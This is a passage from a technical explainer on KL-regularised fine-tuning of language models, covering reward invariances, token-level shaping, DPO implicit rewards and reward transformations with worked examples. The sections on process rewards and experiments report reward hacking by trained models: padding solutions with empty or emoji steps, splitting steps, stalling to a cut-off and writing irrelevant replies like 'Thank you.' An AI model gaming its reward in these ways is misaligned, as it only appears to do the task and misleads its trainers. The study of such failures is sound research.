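The split also gives the value of every other policy. The optimum has a value of log 2.793 = 1.03. The untrained model has an expected reward of 0.7 and no penalty, so its value is 0.70. "Always C", the policy that plain maximisation would choose, has a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.61, so its value is 0.39, which is lower than the untrained model's.

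Calculus leads to the same formula. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets the derivative of the objective to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to 1. At the optimum, the quantity

$$r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

is then the same for every response. In the example it is 1.03 for A, B and C alike. If it were higher for C than for A, moving a little probability from A to C would raise the objective.

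The formula requires $Z$ to be finite. This always holds if the number of responses is finite or the reward has an upper limit, but it can fail for an unbounded reward. Suppose the reference policy gives a response of $n$ words with probability $2^{-n}$, and the reward is 1 per word. At $\beta = 1$, a policy that always writes $n$ words receives a reward of $n$ and a KL penalty of $0.69n$, so longer responses are always better and no optimum exists. At $\beta = 2$, $Z$ is finite and an optimum exists.

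Real training only approximates this optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that common algorithms such as PPO and GRPO optimise substitutes for the objective. The invariances below hold exactly for the objective itself.

### Exactly which changes are harmless

With $\beta$ and the reference policy fixed, two rewards give the same optimal policy if and only if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. This applies to prompts that occur in training and to responses that the reference policy can produce.

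The "if" half holds because adding any number $f(x)$ to the rewards of all responses to prompt $x$ multiplies every weight for that prompt by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$. The sum of the weights grows or shrinks by the same factor, so the factor cancels when we divide each weight by the sum to get the response's probability.

For the "only if" half, take logarithms in the formula for the optimum and solve for the reward:

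$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log\pi^*(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x).$$

If two rewards have the same optimal policy, the first term on the right is the same for both. The rewards can therefore differ only in $\beta\log Z(x)$, which depends on the prompt but not on the response.

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy, and the converse follows from their equation for recovering a reward from its policy. They also show that each equivalence class has exactly one member with $Z(x) = 1$ for every prompt, namely $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. In the example, this member gives A, B and C rewards of −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. The member depends on $\beta$ as well as on the class, and at $\beta$ = 0.5 the rewards become −1.31, −0.31 and 0.69.

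Direct preference optimisation relies on this representative. It substitutes $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model so that the formula fits people's choices. The unknown $\beta\log Z(x)$ would take a great deal of computation to find, but it is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels. The method needs no separate reward model. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same cancellation to train on incomplete rankings, such as rankings of programs that pass different sets of tests.

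If the noise model is right and the comparisons connect all the responses, comparisons of responses to the same prompt also leave only the prompt offset undetermined. They therefore determine everything about the reward that affects the fine-tuned policy. Conversely, someone who knows $\beta$ and both models' probabilities could calculate the reward differences. For C and A, the difference is log(0.529/0.2) − log(0.179/0.5) = 2.

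This class is much smaller than the one for long tasks, where next-state redistribution and any potential-based shaping also leave a soft-optimal policy unchanged. Redistribution is impossible here because the reward depends only on the prompt and the response. Each episode has a single action, so shaping can only add an offset that depends on the prompt. If rewards arrive token by token, shaping between tokens becomes possible, and *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna et al., 2024) widens the equivalence class to include it.

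A prompt offset is harmless even if the network cannot represent the exact optimum, because it shifts every policy's objective by the same amount. The converse, that every harmless change is a prompt offset, requires a flexible policy. Suppose a network can only respond to two equally common prompts in the same way. Raising C's reward by 1 on one prompt and lowering it by 1 on the other then leaves the fine-tuned policy unchanged, although the change is not a prompt offset.

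The "if" half also holds for other penalties, since the argument about equal amounts does not depend on the form of the penalty. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) proves this for a family of divergences that includes KL in both directions. The converse can fail for penalties under which the optimal policy can have zero probability on some response, because lowering that response's reward further does not change the policy.

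An offset that leaves the optimum unchanged can still affect training. Rafailov and colleagues note that leaving out one such offset, the normalising term $\beta\log Z(x)$, can make policy-gradient estimates noisy and learning unstable.

### The example under edited rewards

The table shows the optimal policy for several sets of rewards, all with $\beta$ = 1 and the same reference policy. Plain maximisation would pick C every time in every row.

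| Change | Rewards of A, B, C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| Add 5 to all | 5, 6, 7 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| Double all | 0, 2, 4 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 |
| Raise C to 10 | 0, 1, 10 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.9997 |
| Raise B to 1.9 | 0, 1.9, 2 | 0.126 | 0.504 | 0.371 |
| Lower B to −3 | 0, −3, 2 | 0.251 | 0.007 | 0.742 |

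Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another explains these results:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

Fine-tuning multiplies the odds between two responses by a factor that depends on the gap between their rewards. Adding 5 to all three rewards does not change the gaps or the factors. Doubling the rewards doubles every gap and so squares every factor. The odds of C against A rise from 0.4 under the reference policy to 0.4 × $e^2$ = 3.0 with the original rewards, and to 0.4 × $e^4$ = 21.8 with the doubled ones.

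Raising C's reward to 10 or B's to 1.9 keeps the responses in the same order by reward, as any increasing map would, but changes some reward gaps more than others. The first edit makes the policy almost deterministic. The second makes B more likely than C, because C's remaining reward lead of 0.1 is too small to make up for its lower reference probability.

A small difference in quality between two responses can greatly change their relative odds after fine-tuning. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) consider two responses that people prefer to a fixed answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. If the fixed answer is already good, a reader would hardly notice the difference between the two responses. But their Bradley–Terry rewards differ by 2.3, so at $\beta$ = 1 fine-tuning multiplies the odds of the slightly better one over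 the other by about 10. Some teams deliberately shrink such gaps by applying a non-linear function to the reward. A constant added to all rewards for a prompt can then change the fine-tuned policy, unless they fix that constant before applying the function.

B's reward was already lower than C's, but lowering it further to −3 still changes the fine-tuned policy, because B's weight is part of the sum $Z$. When that weight falls, the probabilities of A and C both rise by 40%, and the odds between them stay the same. A response with a reward of 0 therefore becomes more likely even though its own reward has not changed.

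The edit also makes the trained policy worse under the original objective. That objective equals $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, so a policy trained on the wrong reward loses $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the original optimum $\pi^*$. The policy trained with B at −3 loses 0.31 and scores 0.72, barely more than the untrained model's 0.70.

### Trading reward against β and the reference policy

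Taking logarithms shows how the three ingredients combine:

$$\log\pi^*(y|x) = \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x).$$

The last term only makes the probabilities sum to 1. Changing the reward, $\beta$ and the reference policy together therefore leaves the fine-tuned policy unchanged if $\log\pi_{\text{ref}} + r/\beta$ shifts by the same amount for every response to a given prompt.

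Multiplying the reward and $\beta$ by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged. With rewards of 0, 2 and 4 and $\beta$ = 2, the probabilities are again 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) states that the optimum depends on the reward and the KL coefficient only through their ratio. Because this joint scaling multiplies every policy's objective by the same number, the best policy also stays the same when the network can represent only some policies.

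A value of $\beta$ therefore means little without the scale of the reward, which can change without anyone editing the reward model. In the earlier example, where half the annotators answered at random, the log-odds of preferring C to A fell from 2 to 0.80. A reward model fitted to that pair alone would learn a gap of 0.80, and fine-tuning at $\beta$ = 1 would multiply the odds of C against A by 2.2 instead of 7.4. Replacing the annotators can therefore change the effective strength of the penalty even if $\beta$ stays the same.

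A change of reference policy can also be offset in the reward. In *From r to Q* the KL penalty appears as an extra reward of $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ plus an entropy bonus. Suppose a new reference policy $\pi'_{\text{ref}}$ replaces the old one. Adding

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi'_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

to the reward restores the old sum and hence the old optimum, provided both reference policies can produce the same responses.

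For example, if the new reference policy gives A, B and C a probability of one third each, the optimum under the original rewards becomes 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. Adding log 1.5 = 0.41 to A's reward, log 0.9 = −0.11 to B's and log 0.6 = −0.51 to C's restores the old optimum of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. These corrections work only at $\beta$ = 1. At $\beta$ = 0.5, C gets a probability of 0.705 under the new reference policy and corrected rewards, compared with 0.801 under the old reference policy and original rewards.

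The same sum describes repeated fine-tuning. If a team fine-tunes a model, makes the result the new reference policy, and fine-tunes again with the same reward and $\beta$, the second round adds another $r/\beta$, which has the same effect as doubling the reward in a single round. In the example, the probability of C rises from 0.2 to 0.529 after one round and to 0.801 after two. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) gives the general rule that $m$ such rounds are equivalent to one round against the first reference policy with $\beta$ divided by $m$. Regularly updating the reference policy therefore weakens the penalty, even if $\beta$ never changes.

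### The path of policies as β varies

For a given reward and reference policy, each value of $\beta$ has its own optimum, and together these optima form a path. In the example it runs as follows:

| $\beta$ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.465 | 0.308 | 0.227 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.322 | 0.353 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 |
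| 0.1 | below 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

Dymetman proves that each policy on the path has the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy among all policies with the same expected reward. The path therefore contains the best trade-offs between reward and divergence.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number $k$ does not change the path of policies, but each policy now occurs at a value of $\beta$ that is $k$ times as large. Doubling the rewards therefore gives a different model if a team keeps $\beta$ fixed, but the same model if the team chooses $\beta$ to reach a fixed divergence.

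One point on the path, together with the reference policy, is enough to construct the rest. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, prove that for any positive $\lambda$ the optimum at $\beta/\lambda$ is

$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{1-\lambda}\;\pi^*_{\beta}(y|x)^{\lambda}.$$

For $\lambda$ = 2 in the example, we can square the trained probabilities, divide by the reference probabilities and normalise to get 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801, without knowing the rewards.

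There are too many possible responses to normalise over, so Liu and colleagues mix the two models' next-token scores instead. This is an approximation, but the mixed models behaved very similarly to models retrained at the corresponding $\beta$. At $\lambda$ = 10, far beyond the trained model, one chat model's output began to lose coherence. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the same mixture at each step of an image-generating diffusion model.

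Scaling the rewards by different amounts on different prompts changes the path. Suppose there are two equally common prompts, each with the three responses, reference probabilities and rewards of the example. Under the original rewards, the policy treats both prompts identically at every $\beta$. If the rewards are doubled on the second prompt only, then at $\beta$ = 1 the policy gives C 52.9% of the time on the first prompt and 80.1% of the time on the second. The original rewards don't produce this combination at any $\beta$, so adjusting a shared $\beta$ cannot undo the edit, which would require a separate $\beta$ for each prompt.

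Matrenok and colleagues use such a scale deliberately. They study tasks where an answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and where the goal is for at least one of $k$ attempts to succeed. They prove that the optimum for this goal, with a KL penalty, is the ordinary optimum after multiplying each prompt's rewards by

$$k\,(1-p^*)^{k-1},$$

where $p^*$ is the trained policy's success rate on that prompt.

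With two attempts and $\beta$ = 1, a hard prompt on which the reference policy succeeds 10% of the time has a multiplier of 1.39, and its success rate rises to 31%, compared with 23% under the ordinary reward. An easy prompt with a reference success rate of 90% has a multiplier of 0.17, and its success rate rises to 91% instead of 96%. The best answers to each prompt stay the same, but training shifts towards the hard prompt.

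### Very large and very small β

As $\beta$ grows, $r/\beta$ shrinks towards zero and the optimal policy approaches the reference policy. This limit is the same for every bounded reward, so when $\beta$ is very large, almost any change to the reward has little effect on the optimal policy.

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability moves to the responses with the highest reward. If C alone is best, the limiting policy always produces C, as under plain maximisation. If several responses tie for best, every mixture of them is optimal under plain maximisation, but the KL penalty still selects one. With rewards of 0, 1 and 1 for A, B and C, the limiting policy produces B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4, because the reference policy produces them in the ratio 3 to 2.

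*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves this for rewards that are 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. The limit is the reference policy restricted to correct answers. Of all policies that are always correct, it is the closest to the reference policy.

Responses with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as under the reference policy, at every $\beta$. If the reference policy gives one correct solution 30% of the time and another 0.3% of the time, the first stays a hundred times as common however long the optimisation runs. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* identifies equal rewards for correct answers and a small $\beta$ as a common setting in which the optimum itself concentrates on few responses. The lack of variety then comes from the objective, not from a failure of the optimiser. Making the rarer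 solution more common requires changing the reward or the reference policy.

In the limit as $\beta$ goes to 0, any edit that keeps the same set of best responses leaves the policy unchanged, as under plain maximisation. How small $\beta$ has to be for this depends on the gaps between rewards. Suppose B has a reward of 1 and C has 1.001. In the limit the policy always chooses C, but at $\beta$ = 0.001 C's probability is still only 0.64. At $\beta$ = 1, the policy is practically the same as if the two rewards were equal.

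As $\beta$ approaches 0, a network that cannot represent the exact optimum may approach a different limit. Dymetman illustrates this with five responses, three of them correct. One policy is correct 93% of the time and spreads its correct answers much as the reference policy does. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. Their divergences from the reference policy are 0.44 and 1.22, so the second has the higher objective once $\beta$ is below about 0.064. If these were the only policies available, lowering $\beta$ past that point would change the optimum from the first policy to the second, even though the exact limit resembles the first. Dymetman argues that this mechanism helps explain why models trained on correct-or-incorrect rewards lose variety.

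### Responses the reference policy never gives

If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, the optimal fine-tuned policy does too, because the response's weight is zero times $e^{r/\beta}$, which is zero for any finite reward and any positive $\beta$. Giving the response any probability would also make the KL penalty infinite. Its reward can therefore change to any finite value without changing the optimal policy.

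*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains this in Bayesian terms. The reference policy is the prior over responses, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. A response with zero prior probability therefore has zero posterior probability, whatever its reward.

Language models normally give every sequence of tokens some positive probability, so an exact zero arises only if someone blocks certain outputs. But very small probabilities are common and have nearly the same effect. If the starting model produces C once in a billion attempts, a reward of 2 with the penalty at $\beta$ = 1 leaves C at a few in a billion. C's reward would have to be about 20 higher than A's to make the two equally likely. Training also relies on sampled responses, which would almost never include C, so C's reward would rarely affect the updates.

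Near-zero probabilities also cause numerical problems. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) examines reference policies that are learned from demonstrations and sample actions from a Gaussian distribution. Far from the demonstrated situations, this distribution can become extremely narrow. As it narrows, the KL divergence from the reference policy grows without limit for any policy that acts differently.

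Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, looked for such limits in models trained on automatically checked answers. They sampled each model many times before and after training and recorded which questions it solved at least once. More questions went from solved to unsolved than the reverse. The formula accounts for the few gains but not for the losses. With a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones, the exact optimum multiplies the probability of every correct response by $e^{1/\beta}/Z$, which is never less than 1. The losses must therefore have another cause, such as training without a KL penalty, imperfect optimisation or chance in the sampling.

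## Potential-based shaping at the level of single tokens

A language model writes a response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Treating the whole response as one action excludes rewards given partway through. Many training methods now use such rewards, for example for each correct step in a maths solution. Potential-based shaping explains which of these rewards leave the fine-tuned policy unchanged.

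### Text as a sequence of actions

*From r to Q* defines the state as the prompt plus every token written so far, and the action as the next token. Appending that token deterministically gives the next state. An end token finishes the response, and there is normally no discounting. The reward model usually scores only the finished response, so every token before the end token has a reward of 0.

The KL penalty also splits into tokens. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm in the penalty is a sum with one term per token. The soft Q-function is the reward for a token plus the best expected reward, net of penalties, that can follow it:

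$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta},$$

where $V$ is 0 once the response is finished. The optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}.$$

This is the closed-form optimum applied to a single token, with $Q$ in place of the reward.

Suppose the three responses of the running example are replies to an invitation, each three tokens long. A is "No", "thanks", end. B is "Yes", "fine", end. C is "Yes", "please", end. The reference policy starts with "No" and "Yes" equally often, and continues "Yes" with "fine" 60% of the time and "please" 40% of the time. This gives A, B and C their usual probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A, B and C receive their rewards of 0, 1 and 2 at the end token, and $\beta$ is 1.

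We compute the values backwards from the end of the response. The value is $\log(0.6e + 0.4e^2) = 1.52$ after "Yes", 0 after "No", and 1.03 at the prompt. The optimal policy therefore starts with "Yes" 82.1% of the time and continues it with "please" 64.4% of the time. C then has probability 0.821 × 0.644 = 0.529, the same as when the response was a single choice.

### Why the KL term does not break shaping

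Gleave and Toyer prove that potential-based shaping preserves the soft-optimal policy. Their proof uses an entropy bonus, but it also works with a reference policy. Let $Q'$ be the soft Q-function for the shaped reward. With no discounting, adding $\Phi(s)$ to both sides of its defining equation gives

$$Q'(s,a) + \Phi(s) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s') + \beta\log\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a'|s')\,e^{Q'(s',a')/\beta}.$$

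Raising every Q-value in the next state by the same number raises the logarithm term by that number. We can therefore move $\Phi(s')$ inside the sum:

$$Q'(s,a) + \Phi(s) = r(s,a) + \beta\log\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a'|s')\,e^{(Q'(s',a')+\Phi(s'))/\beta}.$$

So $Q' + \Phi$ satisfies the equation that defines $Q$. That equation has only one solution, because we can compute it backwards from the end of each response, so $Q' = Q - \Phi$. In state $s$, the Q-value of every available token falls by $\Phi(s)$, and so does $V(s)$. This leaves $Q - V$, which determines the policy, unchanged.

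Nothing cancels in this way when the reward is rescaled. Gleave and Toyer remark that multiplying the reward only approximately multiplies $Q - V$, because the logarithm of a sum is not linear. Doubling the rewards in the example raises the probability of starting with "Yes" from 82.1% to 96.3%.

If the potential is zero at the end of every response, the shaping terms for a response add up to $-\Phi(x)$, where $x$ is the prompt. This sum is a prompt offset, so the token-level invariance agrees with the invariance for whole responses. The table shows this for a deliberately misleading potential, which is 1 at the prompt.

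| Response | Original reward of each token | Potential after each token | Shaped reward of each token | Shaped total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: No, thanks, end | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0 | 3, −4, 0 | −1 |
| B: Yes, fine, end | 0, 0, 1 | −2, 3, 0 | −3, 5, −2 | 0 |
| C: Yes, please, end | 0, 0, 2 | −2, 0, 0 | −3, 2, 2 | 1 |

The immediate reward is now 3 for "No" and −3 for "Yes". But the soft Q-values at the prompt both fall by 1, from 0 to −1 for "No" and from 1.52 to 0.52 for "Yes". The gap between them is the same, so the policy still starts with "Yes" 82.1% of the time.

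Text also differs from most environments in that each partial text $s$ can be reached in only one way. Given any extra per-token rewards, we can therefore define $\Phi(s)$ as the sum of those received on the way to $s$, which makes each extra reward a difference in potential. Only the condition at the end can then fail, so the extra rewards leave the fine-tuned policy unchanged if and only if they add up to the same total for every complete response to a given prompt.

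### When a tool or a user writes part of the text

Appending a token has only one possible outcome, so next-state redistribution has nothing to act on, and shaping is the only freedom left.

This changes when a search engine or a user adds text between the model's turns. Suppose an agent can answer from memory for a reward of 0 or call a search tool that fails half the time. A successful search earns 2 and a failed one earns −10. Replacing these rewards with −14 and 6 respectively keeps the expected reward of searching at −4, so the policy doesn't change, but only while the tool's failure rate stays the same.

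The formula for whole responses also fails. Gleave and Toyer show that a trajectory has probability proportional to $e$ raised to its return only if the results of actions are deterministic. Suppose the reference policy calls the tool half the time and $\beta$ is 1. Weighting the three possible trajectories by $e^r$ would give "search succeeds" a probability of 79%, although no policy can get above 50%. The optimal policy calls the tool only 1.8% of the time.

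Shaping remains harmless because the potentials cancel along every transcript, whatever the tool returns. The test on totals is still sufficient, but it is no longer necessary because of redistribution. The KL penalty should cover only the tokens the policy chooses. *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) similarly computes its training loss only on the agent's own tokens.

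### Reading a trained model's per-token scores

Direct preference optimisation fits a language model to comparisons of whole responses, yet the trained model also defines a score for each token. Rafailov and colleagues take logarithms in the formula for the optimal policy and substitute the definition of $Q$:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s).$$

The left side is the token's implicit reward. The right side is the original reward shaped with the potential $V$, and it equals the optimal advantage $Q - V$. Because $V$ is zero at the end of a response, the shaped reward is in the original reward's equivalence class. For a given $\beta$ and reference policy, it is the only reward in that class that a policy's log-ratios can represent.

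In the example, the original reward for C is 2 on the end token and 0 on every earlier token. The implicit rewards are 0.50 for "Yes", 0.48 for "please" and 0 for the end token. Each one measures how much its token improved the response's prospects, so we cannot tell from them which token received the original reward. The implicit rewards would be identical if the 2 had been on "please" instead.

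The token scores also depend on what the reference policy would have written next. If it continued "Yes" with "please" only 10% of the time, "Yes" would score 0.42 and "please" 0.84, even though the reward is the same. Rafailov and colleagues show that the average implicit reward of tokens drawn from the reference policy is $-\beta$ times a KL divergence. This average is negative once the model has changed, so zero is not a neutral score. For the first token in the example, the average is −0.27.

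The evidence that real models assign credit sensibly in this way is qualitative. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then changed a salary and a job level in a correct summary. The per-token scores changed mostly at the two errors. The researchers present this result as encouraging but say larger studies are needed.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) uses scores of this kind to train agents. The scores for a response sum to the original reward plus an offset that depends only on the prompt. Adding them to the original reward therefore has the same effect as doubling it, so it is not harmless shaping.

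### Step rewards that do not cancel

A *process reward* scores the steps of a solution, usually with a network that judges whether each step is correct. Adding up these scores fails the test on totals. If every acceptable step scores 0.9, a ten-step solution totals 9 and a hundred-step solution totals 90, so padding a solution with extra steps raises its reward.

Averaging step scores does not stop models from raising their reward by changing the number of steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that when the average step score made up 40% of the reward, models split simple operations into many tiny steps to raise the share judged correct. When the rewards were instead divided by the number of steps, the models put the whole solution into a single step. *IG-Search* (2026) rewards each search by how much more likely the correct answer becomes with the retrieved documents than with random ones. These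 gains don't cancel either, because each compares the real documents with a hypothetical alternative rather than one state with the next.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a score for the quality of the reasoning so far as the potential, and discusses the result as a case of optimal-policy invariance. When the differences between successive scores are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, but the score of the finished response remains. Unless that score is the same for every response, it acts as a second reward.

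Another common potential is the probability of reaching a correct answer, which ends at 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. If the designer doesn't reset this final value to 0 and gives the shaping terms a weight of 0.3, the reward gap between a correct and a wrong answer grows from 1 to 1.3. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy stays the same, but with one, the change is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by 1.3.

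Less obviously, a length limit can also leave a potential term in the total reward. Suppose the scorer gives an unfinished solution a potential of 0.8, but the model has an even chance of finishing it correctly. If the potential is zero once a response is finished, finishing earns 0.5 on average. Stalling until the limit cuts the response off earns 0.8, unless the designer also sets the potential to zero at the cut-off.

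### Experiments

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, directly compared step scores with their differences. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a KL coefficient of 0.1. Every run rewarded correct answers, and some added step rewards. The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set when the model always picks its most likely next token.

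| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| With step scores added up | 11.2% |
| With differences between step scores | 30.7% |
| With capped step scores | 30.3% |
| With differences between capped scores | 31.4% |

The figure for summed scores comes from the first of five passes through the data, because performance became much worse later. The model had learned to write long strings of empty steps, some just a single word or an emoji, and one response had a return of 146. Using differences between scores prevented this but barely improved on rewarding correct answers alone.

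The differences in this experiment add up to the score of the first step, so they favour responses with a well-rated opening and can change the optimal policy. The capped scores, which give 0 to good steps and a penalty to bad ones, are not potential differences. Training was still stable, which suggests that removing the reward for padding mattered more here than exact invariance.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar collapse in a 7-billion-parameter maths model. When the step scores were summed, training broke down at training step 25. By training step 80, the average score on five benchmarks was about 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. Scoring each response by its lowest step score instead raised the average to 49.3, or 53.3 when a tenth of the problems also had checked answers. Checked answers alone gave 48.3. The lowest score differs between responses,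 so this method changes the objective, and the paper does not claim invariance for it. Without checked answers, the model eventually exploited this method too, by writing irrelevant replies such as "Thank you."

*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) breaks the invariance on purpose. At several points in a solution, it has the model stop and answer immediately a number of times, and it uses the share of correct answers as the potential. The discount falls from 1 towards 0.9 as a segment gets longer. A long segment that leaves the success rate at 0.8 can therefore have a shaping term as low as 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08, which penalises length. The paper compares this method with GRPO, a standard algorithm that here rewarded only the final answer. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 52.1% to 54.7%, from 55.6% to 59.4% and from 74.4% to 77.5% for three base models, and responses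 were 23% to 32% shorter. Every variant tested kept some discounting, so the effect of undiscounted potentials is unknown from these experiments.

SHAPE also uses the potential differences as part of the advantage, the number that sets how much the training algorithm raises or lowers a token's probability. *PGPO* (2026) does something similar for agents that act over several turns. The 1999 theorem covers differences added to the reward, where later terms cancel earlier ones before the algorithm computes advantages. If each token's update uses only its own difference, nothing cancels, and the misleading potential in the table above would push the model towards "No". The method is sound if the potential is the current policy's true chance of success, because the difference is then the true advantage.

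Two other papers do not claim invariance. *TACO* (2026), which rewards useful tool calls, proves that its shaping terms cancel in an idealised setting. It calls this a soundness argument, not a guarantee, partly because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of responses. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a potential that is high along the error-free part of a proof and collapses at the first error. It treats this only as a model of what good step rewards should look like, because the true value of a partial proof is unknown.

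## Ranking-preserving transformations and reward normalisation in training

In *best-of-n sampling*, a model writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest reward. Applying a strictly increasing function to the reward preserves the ranking, so it doesn't change which response the user gets. The function can differ between prompts, because the method only compares responses to the same prompt.

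In the three-response example with $n = 2$, A is selected only if both samples are A, which happens 25% of the time. B is selected 39% of the time and C 36%. These figures stay the same if B's reward rises from 1 to 1.9 or C's rises from 2 to 10. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly is always optimal for best-of-$n$ sampling.

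Under KL-regularised fine-tuning, the same two edits gave very different policies. The choice of increasing reward transformation therefore affects the fine-tuned policy, and several groups have derived transformations from a stated goal.

### Diminishing returns above a reference response

Wang and colleagues call a response good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response. They want the fine-tuned model to favour responses in proportion to their chance of being good, with an exponent to set the strength:

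$$\pi(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\;P(\text{good}\,|\,x,y)^{1/\beta}.$$

This matches the closed-form optimum if the reward is the logarithm of that chance. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward to train on is therefore

$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big),$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reward of the reference response. Well below the reference, $u$ rises almost one for one with $r$. Above it, $u$ flattens out towards zero. In the earlier example of two responses that people prefer to a fixed answer 99% and 99.9% of the time, the factor in favour of the better one falls from about 10 to 1.01.

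If B is the reference response in the running example, the chances that A, B and C are good are 0.27, 0.5 and 0.73. At $\beta$ = 1, the policy produces them with probabilities 0.312, 0.348 and 0.339, whereas with the raw rewards it produced C more than half the time.

Subtracting $r_{\text{ref}}$ is essential because comparisons between responses don't determine the constant offset in a prompt's rewards. Suppose a retrained reward model adds 5 to all three rewards, but the team keeps subtracting the old value of 1. All three responses then score as almost certainly good, and the policy becomes 0.497, 0.301 and 0.202, practically the starting model. If the team instead subtracts B's new reward of 6, the added 5 cancels.

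The reference response sets where returns start to diminish. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt and used the 85th percentile of their rewards.

The transformation also changes what a sum of rewards means. Suppose people prefer one response to the reference 90% of the time for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and prefer another 45% of the time for helpfulness and 99% for harmlessness. The sums of the raw rewards are equal, so fine-tuning on them favours neither response. The sums of the transformed rewards favour the first response by a factor of 0.9 × 0.9 / (0.45 × 0.99) = 1.8. The transformed sum is the logarithm of the chance that a response is good in both respects, provided the two judgements are independent. When Wang and colleagues trained a small model to be both helpful and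 harmless, the transformed sum did better than the raw sum at every level of KL divergence they tried, according to a separate judge model.

### Fitting the reward to how the model will be sampled

A model used with best-of-n sampling does not have to be good on every attempt. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) aims to maximise the *win rate* after sampling, which is how often the final response beats one that the reference model produces by the same procedure. It proves that, for any sampling procedure, ordinary KL-regularised fine-tuning with some transformed reward reaches the best policy for this goal. When the procedure is smooth enough, the transformed reward for a response measures how fast the win rate would rise if the policy gave that response slightly more often. The transformed reward and the optimal policy depend on each other, and solving for both together is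 infeasible for a real language model.

Their practical method starts by replacing each reward with a *calibrated reward*, the chance of beating a random response $z$ from the reference policy, with ties counting half:

$$C(x,y) = P\big(r(x,y) > r(x,z)\big) + \tfrac12 P\big(r(x,y) = r(x,z)\big).$$

In the example, A has a calibrated reward of 0.25, B of 0.65 and C of 0.9. Applying an increasing function to the raw rewards leaves these numbers unchanged, so fine-tuning on them has the same invariance as best-of-n sampling. However, the calibrated rewards don't reflect the sizes of the gaps between raw rewards. C gets 0.9 whether it is slightly better than B or far better. The calibrated rewards also depend on the reference policy. If that policy produced each response a third of the time, they would be 0.17, 0.5 and 0.83.

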